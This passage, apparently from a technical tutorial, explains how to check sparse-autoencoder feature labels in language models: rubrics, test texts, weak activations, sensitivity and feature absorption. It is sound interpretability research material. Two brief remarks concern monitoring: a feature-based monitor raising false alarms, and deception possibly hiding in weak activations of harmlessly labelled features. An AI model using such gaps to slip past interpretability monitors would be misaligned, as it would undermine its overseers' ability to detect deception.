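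Confidence is 2 because nobody has run the tests yet. Every active token in the strongest interval is a cooking temperature, but the weakest interval contains a fever and a waiting time. Three of the five promoted tokens fit the interpretation, and the gap between weights of 1.1 and 0.3 is large enough for the separation point. In the last item, "specificity" means how narrow the interpretation is, whereas elsewhere in this subject it means how often the concept is present when the feature fires.

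The ranges add up to 15, but the maximum is 14. A card can earn the separation point only if some promoted tokens don't fit the interpretation, and then the promoted tokens can't score 3 for consistency. A flawless card scores 3 + 5 + 3 + 0 + 3. A card with a few stray tokens far below the others can reach the same total, with 3 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3. This is reasonable because the small weights on stray tokens may be interference from other features.

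Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" considered a score above 8 quite interpretable. The typical feature scored that high, but the typical neuron didn't. On the invented card, the weakest interval scores 9 although its active tokens hardly fit the interpretation, because the other four items contribute 8 points. The total on such a card would be a poor measure of how well the interpretation holds at weak activations, so the separate items are worth reading too.

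The rubric also has the annotator use the promoted tokens twice, first to form an interpretation and then to rate how well the tokens agree with it. A high score therefore means that one description fits the panels, which is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. A reader can run a better test by writing the hypothesis from the examples alone before looking at the promoted tokens. The rubric has no item for testing the interpretation on new texts or on texts where the feature should not activate.

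### A worked example: the Arabic-script feature

Feature 3450, the Arabic-script feature from the first section, has one great advantage for testing. A computer can recognise Arabic script without any help from the feature, so Bricken and colleagues could check their hypothesis on millions of tokens. Their detector gives a piece of text $s$ the score

$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)} = \log \frac{P(\text{Arabic script} \mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic script})}$$

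The two sides are equal by Bayes' rule, and the right-hand side is easy to estimate. If every character in $s$ falls within Unicode's ranges for Arabic script, the numerator is 1. If any character falls outside them, the detector sets the numerator to one in ten billion. For tokens that are only part of a character, the researchers counted how often a random sample of their occurrences belonged to Arabic script. Because 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, a fully Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string with a foreign character about −16. Each token gets the highest score of any stretch of text that ends with it.

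**Specificity.** Overall, 81% of the feature's firings are on Arabic script, more than 600 times the background rate of 0.13%. The share is 25% where the feature is barely active and 98% where the activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the background rate, so the weak firings are far from random, though most of them are on something else. The detector classifies punctuation as non-Arabic, even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, which may explain some of the apparent errors. Most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text.

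**Sensitivity.** None of these percentages measures how much Arabic text the feature misses. A feature that fired on only one Arabic token in a thousand could have the same 81%. Feature 3450 misses the prefix "al-" ("the"), as mentioned in the first section. Feature 3134 fires there instead and is also specific to Arabic script, and at least two more features help represent such text.

Kim and colleagues describe a similar gap in a feature of Gemma 2 9B. It fired on words that begin with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which had its own feature. Both features' labels looked accurate, and a researcher noticed the division only by comparing the two sets of examples. When a feature unexpectedly fails to fire, it can therefore help to check which other features are active there.

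Over 40 million tokens, the activation of feature 3450 had a correlation of 0.74 with the detector's score (negative scores were set to zero). A correlation falls if the feature fires in the wrong places or misses the right ones. For two rare yes-or-no signals, it is close to the square root of specificity times sensitivity, so a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81% would imply a sensitivity of about 68%. This is only a rough estimate, because activations and scores vary in size.

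**Effects on the output.** Most of the feature's logit weights are near zero, but a much smaller group is strongly positive. This group consists of Arabic characters and tokens such as `\xd8` and `\xd9`, which often form the first half of an Arabic character. In a short passage where the feature was active on every token, ablating it worsened the model's predictions of all the Arabic tokens and improved its prediction of the full stop. Bricken and colleagues saw the same pattern in examples near the maximum activation and at about half of it, with larger effects near the maximum. The only tokens the feature made less likely were punctuation marks that other scripts also use.

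The researchers also gave the model the prompt "1,2,3,4,5,6,7,8,9,10" and held the feature at its highest observed activation while the model continued the text. Although the prompt has nothing to do with Arabic, the continuation matched the interpretation.

The promoted tokens help to show what the label "Arabic" means for feature 3450, which promotes pieces of Arabic writing. Neuronpedia has a card for a feature in another model whose most promoted tokens include " Arabic", " Hebrew", " Persian" and " Quran", which are English words about languages and cultures. The label "Arabic" might seem to suit both features. An English sentence about learning Arabic and a sentence written in Arabic would make a good first pair of tests.

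Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose features like this one because these were easy to analyse. They mention that a simple detector would be hard to define for text about fantasy games. Most hypotheses present the same difficulty, so a reader has to test them with individual texts.

### A worked example: the code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. They began with a short Python function for adding two numbers, in which someone had misspelt the variable "right" as "rihgt". The feature fired almost continuously once the model reached the misspelling. At least four hypotheses could explain this, and the researchers' next tests separated them:

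| Test | Typo in Python | Any typo | Typo in code | Error in code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt variable in Python | fires | fires | fires | fires | fired |
| Similar bugs in C and Scheme | silent | fires | fires | fires | fired |
| Typos in English prose | silent | fires | silent | silent | silent |
| Division by zero | silent | silent | silent | fires | fired |

The first three tests all fitted "typo in code", and a reader might have stopped there. But the feature also fired on division by zero, which contains no misspelling, so the hypothesis was too narrow. It fired on invalid input to functions as well. In the earlier examples from *SAGE*, testing instead replaced a broad label with a narrow one. A reader needs tests in both directions, using texts just outside the hypothesis that should not activate the feature and related texts that might.

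Templeton and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code, though they didn't claim that it covers all of them. They suspected that many other features represent different kinds of error. Steering, described in the previous section, provided separate evidence that the feature affects how Claude handles bugs.

The strongest examples also fit another interpretation, "code that will fail, whether by accident or on purpose". Several come from code written to fail, with names such as `thisFunctionCrashes` and `notAValidPythonModule`. Another contains `exit 1`, a normal way for a script to report failure. The misspelt variable fits too. One way to distinguish this interpretation from "errors in code" would be to test the feature on a correct program that deliberately stops with an error message and has a name that gives no hint of trouble.

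### Testing new texts on Neuronpedia

Readers can run tests like these without writing code. They type text into the box on a Neuronpedia card, and the site runs it through the model and the SAE and shows the activation on each token.

Readers can't answer every question they have about fixed examples from the examples alone. For this reason, one researcher who used Kim and colleagues' system, which had only fixed examples, asked for a way to enter text. By entering text, a reader can compare two sentences that differ in a single word, whereas the examples on a card differ in topic, wording and length all at once. A reader can also try text that the original sample may not have contained.

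*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Neuronpedia's label for a feature of Gemma 2 9B. The label was about coding syntax and web development, but a sentence written from it, about buttons in an HTML template, had an activation of 0. A sentence about the programming language Dart and its software library Flutter reached 135.5. This exceeded the highest activation listed for the feature, 80.6, because the maximum on a card is only the highest value in one sample of text.

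The HTML sentence shows that the label was too broad, but the Dart sentence doesn't establish what the feature responds to. It could be Flutter, `dart:core`, "Zone", "async" or "Future", all of which the sentence mentions. To find out which, a reader could remove them one at a time, or describe the same operation in another programming language. Labels often fail this kind of test. He and colleagues wrote texts from Neuronpedia's default labels for features in the same model, and only 21% in one layer and 28% in another activated the feature strongly enough to pass.

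If a short test sentence activates the feature, the cause must be somewhere in that sentence. A sentence that fails to activate it is harder to interpret, because the hypothesis may be wrong or the feature may need context that the sentence lacks. It therefore helps to test a snippet from the card first. If the snippet no longer activates the feature, the cause was probably in the part of the original text that the card cut off. If it does, the reader can change one thing in it at a time. The agent built by Liu and colleagues uses a similar method, adjusting the words around a token to find the conditions under which the feature fires.

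Live tests can't replace the examples, because people test only what they think of. Someone who has just seen a misspelt variable might not think to try division by zero, but a search through millions of tokens may turn up such a case. It often works best to test a hypothesis, then use the result to look through the examples again for cases that suggest another test.

Neuronpedia stores the results of its searches and steering runs, but not of one-off tests on a single feature. Anyone who wants others to check an interpretation therefore needs to record every test, including those that went against it, with the text, the tokens on which the feature fired and its activation on each.

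## Checking the weaker activations

Testing a hypothesis on clear sentences, as in the previous section, mostly produces strong activations. Many of a feature's activations are much weaker, and these can come from different kinds of text.

### One meaning at the top, several further down

Suppose a unit fires 10,000 times in a sample, with a highest activation of 10. Someone reads every snippet and sorts the firings by topic:

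| Activation interval | Firings | Knitting patterns | Tax rules | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–8 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 0 |
| 4–6 | 1,000 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| 2–4 | 2,600 | 260 | 1,300 | 1,040 |
| 0–2 | 6,000 | 120 | 1,200 | 4,680 |

The top 20 examples are all about knitting, so a card that shows only those makes the unit look like one for knitting patterns. But knitting accounts for only 11.5% of the firings, and tax rules account for 30%. A random draw of 20 firings would include about two on knitting.

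This can happen because an activation depends on both how strongly the model represents a topic and how closely the topic's direction matches the unit's encoder row. Suppose the match is 0.9 for knitting and 0.6 for tax. If the model represents both topics equally strongly, tax activates the unit two thirds as strongly as knitting does. A tax passage can reach the top of the list only if the model represents tax at least one and a half times as strongly as it represents knitting in the best knitting passages. Tax passages can therefore be far more common than knitting passages and still never appear in the top 20.

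For features that fire on only a few different tokens, a graph of how often each token appears in each activation range can reveal the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) uses such a graph to show that one feature fired only on apostrophes, at every level of activation. By comparison, the single entry of the model's activity vector that best represented apostrophes carried different information at different levels. The graph is less useful for a feature such as "knitting patterns", which could fire on hundreds of different words.

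### The 2023 interval study

Bricken and colleagues designed their blinded study with this problem in mind. They thought their earlier work had relied too heavily on the strongest examples, and had noticed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until someone examines their weaker activations. Their annotator therefore applied the rubric from the previous section to individual activation intervals. Each unit had 11 intervals.

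The annotator scored 412 intervals across 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals. A score of 0 means that the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis. Among the features, intervals with stronger activations were more consistent with the overall interpretation than those with weaker activations.

The gap between features and neurons is too large for small differences in judgement to explain. But the study had only one annotator, Adam Jermyn, who was an author of the paper and helped write the rubric. Blinding made it harder for him to favour features, but another reader might have interpreted them differently. The features also came from a one-layer model, and the researchers had already excluded the 460 that never fired or fired extremely rarely.

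The median of 12 is also easy to misread, because equal intervals overrepresent rare, strong activations. If the annotator had scored all five intervals of the knitting unit, only one score in five would have come from the weakest interval, which contains 60% of the firings. The median over intervals can therefore be high even when the fit is poor for the typical firing.

A larger, automated comparison gave the same ranking. Claude wrote a label for each unit and then used it to predict activations on 60 nine-token snippets, half of which came from across the activation intervals. Its predictions were significantly better for features than for neurons. Bricken and colleagues included weak activations because OpenAI's earlier test of neuron labels had combined the strongest examples with random text. A feature that rarely fires is inactive on almost all random text, so that kind of test mainly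 measures whether a label can distinguish strong activations from none.

### Specificity in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues examined weak activations in a much larger model the following year. No simple program can recognise a passing reference to a landmark, so they asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to grade how well each firing matched a feature's description. The scale had four grades:

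- 0: the description has nothing to do with the text
- 1: it fits the wider context only, or is vaguely related
- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or fits the text near them
- 3: it clearly identifies the highlighted text

"Scaling Monosemanticity" graded about 1,000 activations of each of four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. It also checked some of the grades by hand. For all four features, the strongest activations closely matched the description, and the grades fell as the activations weakened.

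The change is clearest in the Golden Gate Bridge feature, whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the bridge. Its weaker activations include references to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments elsewhere. The transit feature fires strongly on trains, ferries and tunnels, but some of its weak activations are on assembly instructions for matching parts to through-holes.

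The researchers picked these features for their straightforward interpretations, so the results don't show how specific a typical feature is. In a separate comparison, they found randomly chosen features were significantly more specific than neurons in the preceding layer.

The blog post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* draws a less favourable conclusion from the same graph. It notes that the median firing of the Golden Gate Bridge feature had a grade of 0, and gives a rough visual estimate that the name suits less than 10% of the firings. On this view, the name is like calling water "the drowning liquid", which describes an extreme case and leaves out nearly everything else.

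The post recommends printing the share of firings beside each activation interval, for example "0.4% of activations". This would be an easy improvement to any card that samples from equal intervals.

Whether weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Researchers steer a model with the Golden Gate Bridge feature by setting it to a very high value, where its meaning is clear. A monitor that stops a model whenever its code-error feature fires would also stop it on weak activations. According to the blog post, such a monitor would raise many false alarms, and a higher threshold would reduce them but miss some real errors.

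### Why weak activations are untidy

Templeton and colleagues list several possible explanations and don't choose between them. Each would lead a reader to expect somewhat different examples at the weak end of the Golden Gate Bridge card:

| Explanation | What the weak examples would look like |
|---|---|
| Activation reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present | Ambiguous text, such as "the bridge" in a story that hasn't yet named the city |
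| The feature fires weakly on related ideas | Clear references to Alcatraz or another famous bridge |
| Other directions in the model interfere | Unrelated topics whose directions happen to overlap with the bridge's |
| The SAE learned a slightly wrong direction | One or two other topics that keep coming back |
| The label is slightly wrong | Text that fits a different label, which also covers the strong examples |

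A small error in a feature's encoder direction can visibly affect its weaker activations. Suppose an SAE's encoder row is 20 degrees away from the direction the model uses for the bridge. When the model represents the bridge at a strength of 10, the feature's activation is 10 × cos 20°, or 9.4, which is close to the correct value. But if the row tilts exactly towards the direction for some unrelated topic, that topic at the same strength produces an activation of 10 × sin 20°, or 3.4. The strong examples would look correct, while the unrelated topic would fill the lower intervals. Bricken and colleagues suggested this kind of error as one reason for the inconsistent weak intervals in their study.

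Interference could produce almost the same card. If the model's directions for the two topics overlap, the model can't separate them completely, and even a perfectly trained SAE might not help. A reader can't tell from the examples alone which of the two causes produced the card.

Sometimes the label is wrong, as with the DNA feature from the one-layer model. Bricken and colleagues compared that feature with a simple detector for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The two often disagreed at low activations, which made the feature look unspecific. But when the researchers read a set of random examples, the feature was right in all but two of the disagreements. The detector had missed DNA sequences with spaces, such as "TGG AGT". The through-holes may be a similar case. If the transit feature represents ways of passing through something, its weak activations are reasonable and the label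 "transit infrastructure" is too narrow.

Templeton and colleagues doubt that the very weakest activations mean much. They found that setting every activation below a threshold to zero can make weak activations more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse.

### Do strong activations matter most?

Both Anthropic papers answer concerns about weak activations by arguing that strong ones have the largest effect on the model's output. The argument holds almost exactly in a one-layer model, because a feature changes the next-token scores almost in proportion to its activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the argument rests on conjecture and rules of thumb for larger models.

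The weighted histograms described earlier follow the same reasoning. A commenter on the blog post proposed judging the Golden Gate Bridge label in a similar way, by dividing the activation on references to the bridge by the feature's total activation. The knitting unit shows how much difference this makes, if we assume that the firings in each interval average its midpoint:

| Activation interval | On knitting | Share of firings | Share of total activation |
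|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 | 100% | 1% | 4% |
| 6–8 | 90% | 3% | 10% |
| 4–6 | 40% | 10% | 23% |
| 2–4 | 10% | 26% | 36% |
| 0–2 | 2% | 60% | 28% |

The weakest interval contains 60% of the firings but only 28% of the total activation. The label "knitting patterns" fits 11.5% of the firings and 26% of the total activation, so most of the unit's activation still comes from other topics. Squaring the activations, as the SAE's reconstruction error does, raises the knitting share to 44%. Weighting by activation therefore reduces the problem for this unit but doesn't remove it. For the Arabic-script feature, the label fits most of the firings and most of the total activation, so the choice of measure matters much less.

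Researchers make the same choice when they test labels, often without mentioning it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tests each label on up to 50 activating examples from across the four quartiles, which gives weak and strong activations equal weight.

The commenter also argued against ignoring weak activations, even if each has a small effect, because later parts of the model may combine several features. If a later feature depends on both the Golden Gate Bridge feature and one for positive sentiment, someone who understands only the bridge feature's strong activations can't explain what happens when the bridge feature is weakly active. In principle, something important such as deception could consist of weak activations in several features at once, each with a harmless label based on its strongest examples.

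### An attempt to remove weak activations

If weak activations cause the trouble, one solution is to train features that can't have them. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, set every active feature to 1 and all the others to 0. They applied this to SAEs and to transcoders, which are similar networks that predict a component's output from its input instead of reconstructing that input. Most of their results are for transcoders trained on SmolLM2-135M, a small open language model.

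An ordinary transcoder feature illustrates the problem. Its activations in the top seven deciles by rank fall on explanatory text in Python code, but those in the lowest deciles fall on a wide range of text unrelated to code.

To compare the two designs, the researchers sampled 100 features from each of four layers. Llama 3.1 wrote a label for each feature from 40 text sequences spread evenly across the feature's activation deciles. The model then used the label to classify 50 sequences on which the feature fired, also from all deciles, and 50 random ones on which it didn't. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines specificity and sensitivity. In the fuzzing test, which checks whether the highlighting marks the right tokens, binary features scored at least as well as ordinary ones in every layer.

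That result counts every feature equally, however often it fires. When the researchers weighted the scores by firing frequency, binary features often did worse, because a few of them fired extremely often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature fired on more than half of all tokens, and its examples had no recognisable pattern. No ordinary feature in that layer fired on more than 10% of tokens.

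A single frequent feature can greatly lower the average score when features are weighted by how often they fire. Suppose 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, while one fires on 50% of tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is about 0.90, but the weighted average is about 0.57, because the frequent feature accounts for more than four fifths of all firings.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that training moved the information from weak activations into these very frequent features. They see this as support for the idea that polysemanticity can only be moved, not eliminated, though they say they can't prove it. Binary features also made the language model's predictions worse when the researchers replaced the original output with the transcoder's. They concluded that they couldn't recommend the method for most purposes.

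Their results for the larger SmolLM2-1.7B are more favourable to binary features:

| F1 score, SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, all features equal | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, all features equal | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

Binary features did better on all four measures, including the weighted ones. These figures come from a single training run of each type, compared with three for the smaller model, but they suggest that frequent features don't always cancel out the benefit.

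Another experiment suggests that firings without a clear meaning still contribute to the language model's predictions. The researchers sorted the features of a binary transcoder by fuzzing score, divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings, and removed one group at a time. Each removal harmed the predictions by nearly the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which had a noticeably larger effect. If the uninterpretable firings were just noise, removing them should have done much less harm.

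### Features that contribute the most activation

In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) argue that averages over features can hide polysemanticity, because a few features contribute much more activation than the rest. They measure a feature's dominance as its share of all the activation on a token. If three features are active at 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 60%, 30% and 10%. Across the SAEs they examined, each with thousands of features, the ten features that fired most often together contributed a median of 7.8% of the activation.

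Zhang and Wang also changed how the label is tested. A yes-or-no test, such as detection, checks only whether the feature fires, not how strongly. They instead show a language model three texts, one each from the feature's low, medium and high activations, and ask it to rank them by activation strength using only the label. Random guessing would get the full order right one time in six.

The researchers first checked the method on 80 artificial features. For each, they compared the correct label with one that swapped the descriptions of medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct label higher for all 80 features. A test based on predicting activations in fixed bins did so for 67, and yes-or-no tests did so for at most 22.

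The researchers then applied the ranking test to more than 28,000 features from over 600 SAEs. The language model ordered the texts correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% for the others. It did worse on the most dominant features in about 65% of the SAEs. On average, the gap remained when the researchers asked for longer labels, compared features with similar firing frequencies, or changed which language models wrote and tested the labels.

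A gap of 2.3 percentage points is small, but it varied with the type of SAE:

| Type of SAE | Most dominant quarter | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 61.5% | 67.4% |
| TopK | 59.2% | 64.3% |
| Standard ReLU | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58.7% | 57.6% |
| Gated | 60.8% | 59.1% |

The small advantages for dominant features in the last two rows were not statistically significant. Zhang and Wang think the usual gap may be missing there because those SAEs had many features active at once.

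This result complicates the reply that strong activations matter most. Weighting by activation gives dominant features more influence, and in many SAEs the labels of those features work slightly less well. But a wrong ranking doesn't prove that a feature is polysemantic. A feature could fire only on Arabic script, with a strength that depends on the position in the sentence. The label "Arabic script" would then be correct but wouldn't help rank three Arabic texts. Zhang and Wang partly address this with 210 SAEs trained on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts and didn't need a language model as a judge. In those SAEs, too, the firings of dominant features were less likely to stay within a single concept.

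Dominant features also tended to have more near-duplicates, with 1.64 times the average number of close matches in direction in the median SAE. In one SAE, a feature that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" shared only 7 firings, out of 316 for one and 57 for the other. Yet adding either feature's direction to the model's activity had a very similar effect on its output. Each feature would probably have a tidy card, but neither card would show that their effects are similar.

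### Can a score measure polysemanticity?

These comparisons depend on scores meant to show whether a feature has one meaning. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proposes a way to check those scores. It first shows why even the best possible SAE may mix concepts.

Suppose an SAE has only two features for three concepts. One feature represents umbrellas, the other represents a third concept, and rain has no feature. Umbrellas appear with rain on 6% of tokens and without it on 4%. If the umbrella feature changes to represent umbrellas and rain together, the reconstruction improves on the 6% and gets worse on the 4%. The mixed feature therefore gives a lower average error, and training will favour it. The mixture depends on how often the concepts occur together in the text, as well as on the SAE.

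More generally, requiring each feature to have one meaning can never improve the best achievable combination of accuracy and sparsity, and often makes it worse. Mencattini and colleagues turn this into a test. Let $R$ be the average number of active features, $D$ the reconstruction error and $\hat{P}$ a proposed measure of polysemanticity. They take every pair of SAEs in which

$$R_i \le R_j \quad\text{and}\quad D_i \le D_j,$$

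with at least one of the two strictly smaller. SAE $i$ is under tighter limits, so a good measure should not rate it as less polysemantic than SAE $j$. The violation rate $V$ is the fraction of pairs for which $\hat{P}_i < \hat{P}_j$. It is 0 for a perfect measure and about 0.5 for a random one. A second number, $\rho$, is a rank correlation across all the SAEs, with 1 as the ideal.

The researchers applied both to the nine measures in *SAEBench*, using published SAEs for Google's Gemma. These are four of the results for TopK SAEs:

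| Measure | $V$ | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (whether a few features can identify a known concept) | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| Unlearning | 0.76 | −0.54 |
| Automated interpretability score | 0.89 | −0.68 |

None of the nine metrics clearly passed. The automated interpretability score did worst, moving in the opposite direction from the prediction in 89% of the pairs. It also takes the most compute because it uses a language model as a judge.

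This is a reason for caution about the score, but the test also has a weakness. The theory describes the best possible SAE under given limits, and real SAEs can fall short by different amounts. An SAE with both fewer active features and lower error than another may simply have more features in total or better training, and either could also make its features cleaner. In that case the automated score could be right and still fail the test. Mencattini and colleagues present their criterion as necessary but not sufficient, so a measure that passed could still track something other than polysemanticity.

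## Checking texts on which the feature stays silent

The feature fires on both strong and weak examples, so a card built only from them cannot show text that fits the label but does not activate the feature.

### What a list of firings leaves out

Suppose a concept occurs on 1,000 tokens in a sample of a million. A feature fires on 400 tokens, and 380 of those express the concept:

| | Concept present | Concept absent | Total |
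|---|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Feature silent | 620 | 998,980 | 999,600 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The top row gives the specificity, 380 out of 400, or 95%. The left-hand column gives the sensitivity, 380 out of 1,000, or 38%. All the snippets on a card come from the top row. If the 20 firings that don't fit the label are weak, every top example fits it, and the card could look the same as one for a feature that fires on all 1,000 tokens.

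The problem may not show up in automated scores either. Tests such as detection compare text where a feature fires with random text where it is silent. Only 620 of the 999,600 silent tokens express the concept, so a random sample of 100 has about a 6% chance of including at least one of them. Readers could spot the gap from the card's density of 0.04% only if they knew that the concept occurs on 0.1% of tokens.

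A miss sometimes appears by chance inside an example, as with the Arabic prefix "al-" or the uncoloured "Search" that Quirke and colleagues noticed on the card of a feature for searching. But these chance finds don't show how many misses there are.

### Looking for the concept in other text

To measure sensitivity, researchers need texts that contain the concept and were chosen without regard to where the feature fires. No simple program can find such texts for a concept like brain science.

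As a basic check in 2024, Templeton and colleagues took the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, removed any English in brackets, and ran each version through Claude 3 Sonnet. The Golden Gate Bridge feature fired strongly every time and had the highest average activation of any feature. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't depend on English words. But it is a small test of one feature, and because these sentences are about as clear as references to the bridge get, it doesn't show how often the feature misses a passing mention.

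Two months later, in *Measuring feature sensitivity using dataset filtering*, Turner, Jermyn and Batson ran a broader test on the four features whose specificity the earlier study had graded. For each feature, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens from 0 to 10 for relevance to the feature's concept. The researchers used a generous rule that counted a feature as firing if it was active on any token in the snippet.

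*Scaling Monosemanticity* found too few snippets about the Golden Gate Bridge to test that feature. The features for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions mostly stayed silent, even on snippets that Claude rated highly relevant, such as a scientific passage on why nerve fibres don't grow through scar tissue, a question about tunnel-boring machines, and a description of Angkor Wat.

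Other features fired on some of this text. One that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired in every snippet rated at least 9 for that concept. Another fires close to the word "brain", often where the brain-sciences feature does not. Turner and colleagues therefore warn against using one feature's sensitivity to judge how well an SAE represents a concept. Still, they could not account for all the clear instances of a concept by combining interpretable features.

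These misses may also mean that the labels were too broad. Templeton and colleagues had already suggested that many features may represent something more specific than their visualisations show. The brain-sciences feature may be one of these. In its published top examples, people mostly recommend books about the brain or ask whether to study neuroscience. If the feature responds to that kind of conversation, we would not expect it to fire on a laboratory report about nerve fibres.

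An inaccurate label can make even a reliable feature look insensitive. For example, a test based on the "web development" label that He and colleagues examined would have used more text like the HTML sentence, on which the feature stayed at zero. The feature would have scored low because the label was inaccurate.

### Testing sensitivity without a label

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this difficulty by not using a label at all. Their method has four steps:

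1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 snippets that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and five come from draws weighted by activation. Each snippet has ten tokens on either side of the active one.
2. Show the snippets to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, with the active tokens marked. Ask it for new texts that keep whatever the examples share and vary only in the ways the examples vary.
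3. Run ten of the new texts through the original model and the SAE.
4. Calculate sensitivity as the share of the ten texts that activate the feature.

When the researchers added an automatically written label to the instructions, the new texts activated the features less often. They think this was because some labels were too general.

The main test used an SAE with about 1 million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From a sample of 10,000 features, 2,061 met the requirements for the test, and most of these had high sensitivity. But some features with good automated interpretability scores had low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, 23 had 0.2 or less, and eight didn't fire on any of the new texts. Across all the features tested, the correlation between interpretability score and sensitivity was only 0.24.

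Ten texts per feature give a rough estimate of its sensitivity. If a feature's true sensitivity is 0.8 and the texts are independent, it has about a 3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less, and less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring 0.2 or less. Chance could therefore explain the scores of some of the 82 features, but hardly any of the 23.

A more serious possibility is that GPT-4.1-mini misunderstood the examples and wrote texts that shouldn't have activated the feature. To check this, Tian and colleagues had people compare 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. All the features had interpretability scores of at least 0.9. The results were:

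| Source of the text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but failed to activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
| Another true example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

The annotators rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated", so most of the failures were real misses, as far as a person reading the card could tell. With only 24 true examples, the check was too small to detect a modest difference between the first two rows. At least one annotator was also an author, though the blinding reduces the risk of bias.

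Another weakness is that in about 30% of the generated texts, no more than five tokens come before the words meant to activate the feature. Most of these texts still activated it, but they failed more often than texts with longer lead-ins. The researchers say this may explain three of the eight features with zero sensitivity.

These results seem much better than those of Turner and colleagues, but the tests differed. Turner and colleagues tested features on everything that fitted a broad description, while Tian and colleagues used close imitations of each feature's own examples, mostly the strongest ones. A feature for conversations about neuroscience books could do very well on Tian and colleagues' test and badly on the broader one.

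### Wider SAEs and shortened examples

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider. Tian and colleagues measured it in 29 published SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The averages were 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about 1 million. The decline remained after they adjusted for how often features fire. They also found the decline in all seven designs they tested in a separate collection of smaller SAEs.

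These averages leave out many features. A feature had to fire often enough to supply 15 examples, and at least 90% of those examples had to activate it again after the researchers cut them down to short snippets. With 15 examples, one failure was acceptable but two were not. This second requirement removed more than half of the features that had enough examples:

| Features in the SAE | Features with enough examples | Excluded after shortening |
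|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 73% |
| 1 million | 2,278 | 79% |

The exclusions matter to people who read feature cards because many cards print snippets of about this length. In the widest SAEs, nearly four fifths of the features failed on at least two of their 15 examples without the surrounding text.

Because of these exclusions, the sensitivity figures describe only fairly common features that need little context. The excluded features could be more or less sensitive with their full context. Sensitivity still declined with width when the researchers tried other cut-offs, so the 90% rule alone doesn't explain the decline.

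### Feature absorption

One cause of misses is feature absorption, which arises from SAE training. A general feature doesn't fire on certain cases because a narrower feature fires there and takes over its contribution.

Take the word "short", which also starts with S. Suppose the model represents these two facts with perpendicular directions $\mathbf{s}$ and $\mathbf{t}$, each of length 1, so that its activity on "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$. An SAE could reconstruct this in two ways:

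| | "Starts with S" feature | "Short" feature | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1, direction $\mathbf{s}$ | 1, direction $\mathbf{t}$ | 2 |
| Absorption | 0 | 1.41, direction $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 |

Both reconstructions are perfect, but SAE training penalises every unit of activation, so absorption gets a smaller penalty. The general feature then must not activate on "short", or the reconstruction would include $\mathbf{s}$ twice. TopK SAEs also favour absorption, because it uses one of the k active features allowed instead of two. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove that both kinds of training favour absorption when the reconstruction is equally good.

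Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *A is for Absorption* and demonstrated it by training an SAE with four features on artificial data with four known concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. The researchers then changed the data so that one concept, present in 5% of cases, occurred only together with another, present in 25%. The SAE's feature for the more common concept then did not fire when the rarer one was present. It had perfect specificity but only 80% sensitivity, because it missed 5 of every 25 cases in which the more common concept was present.

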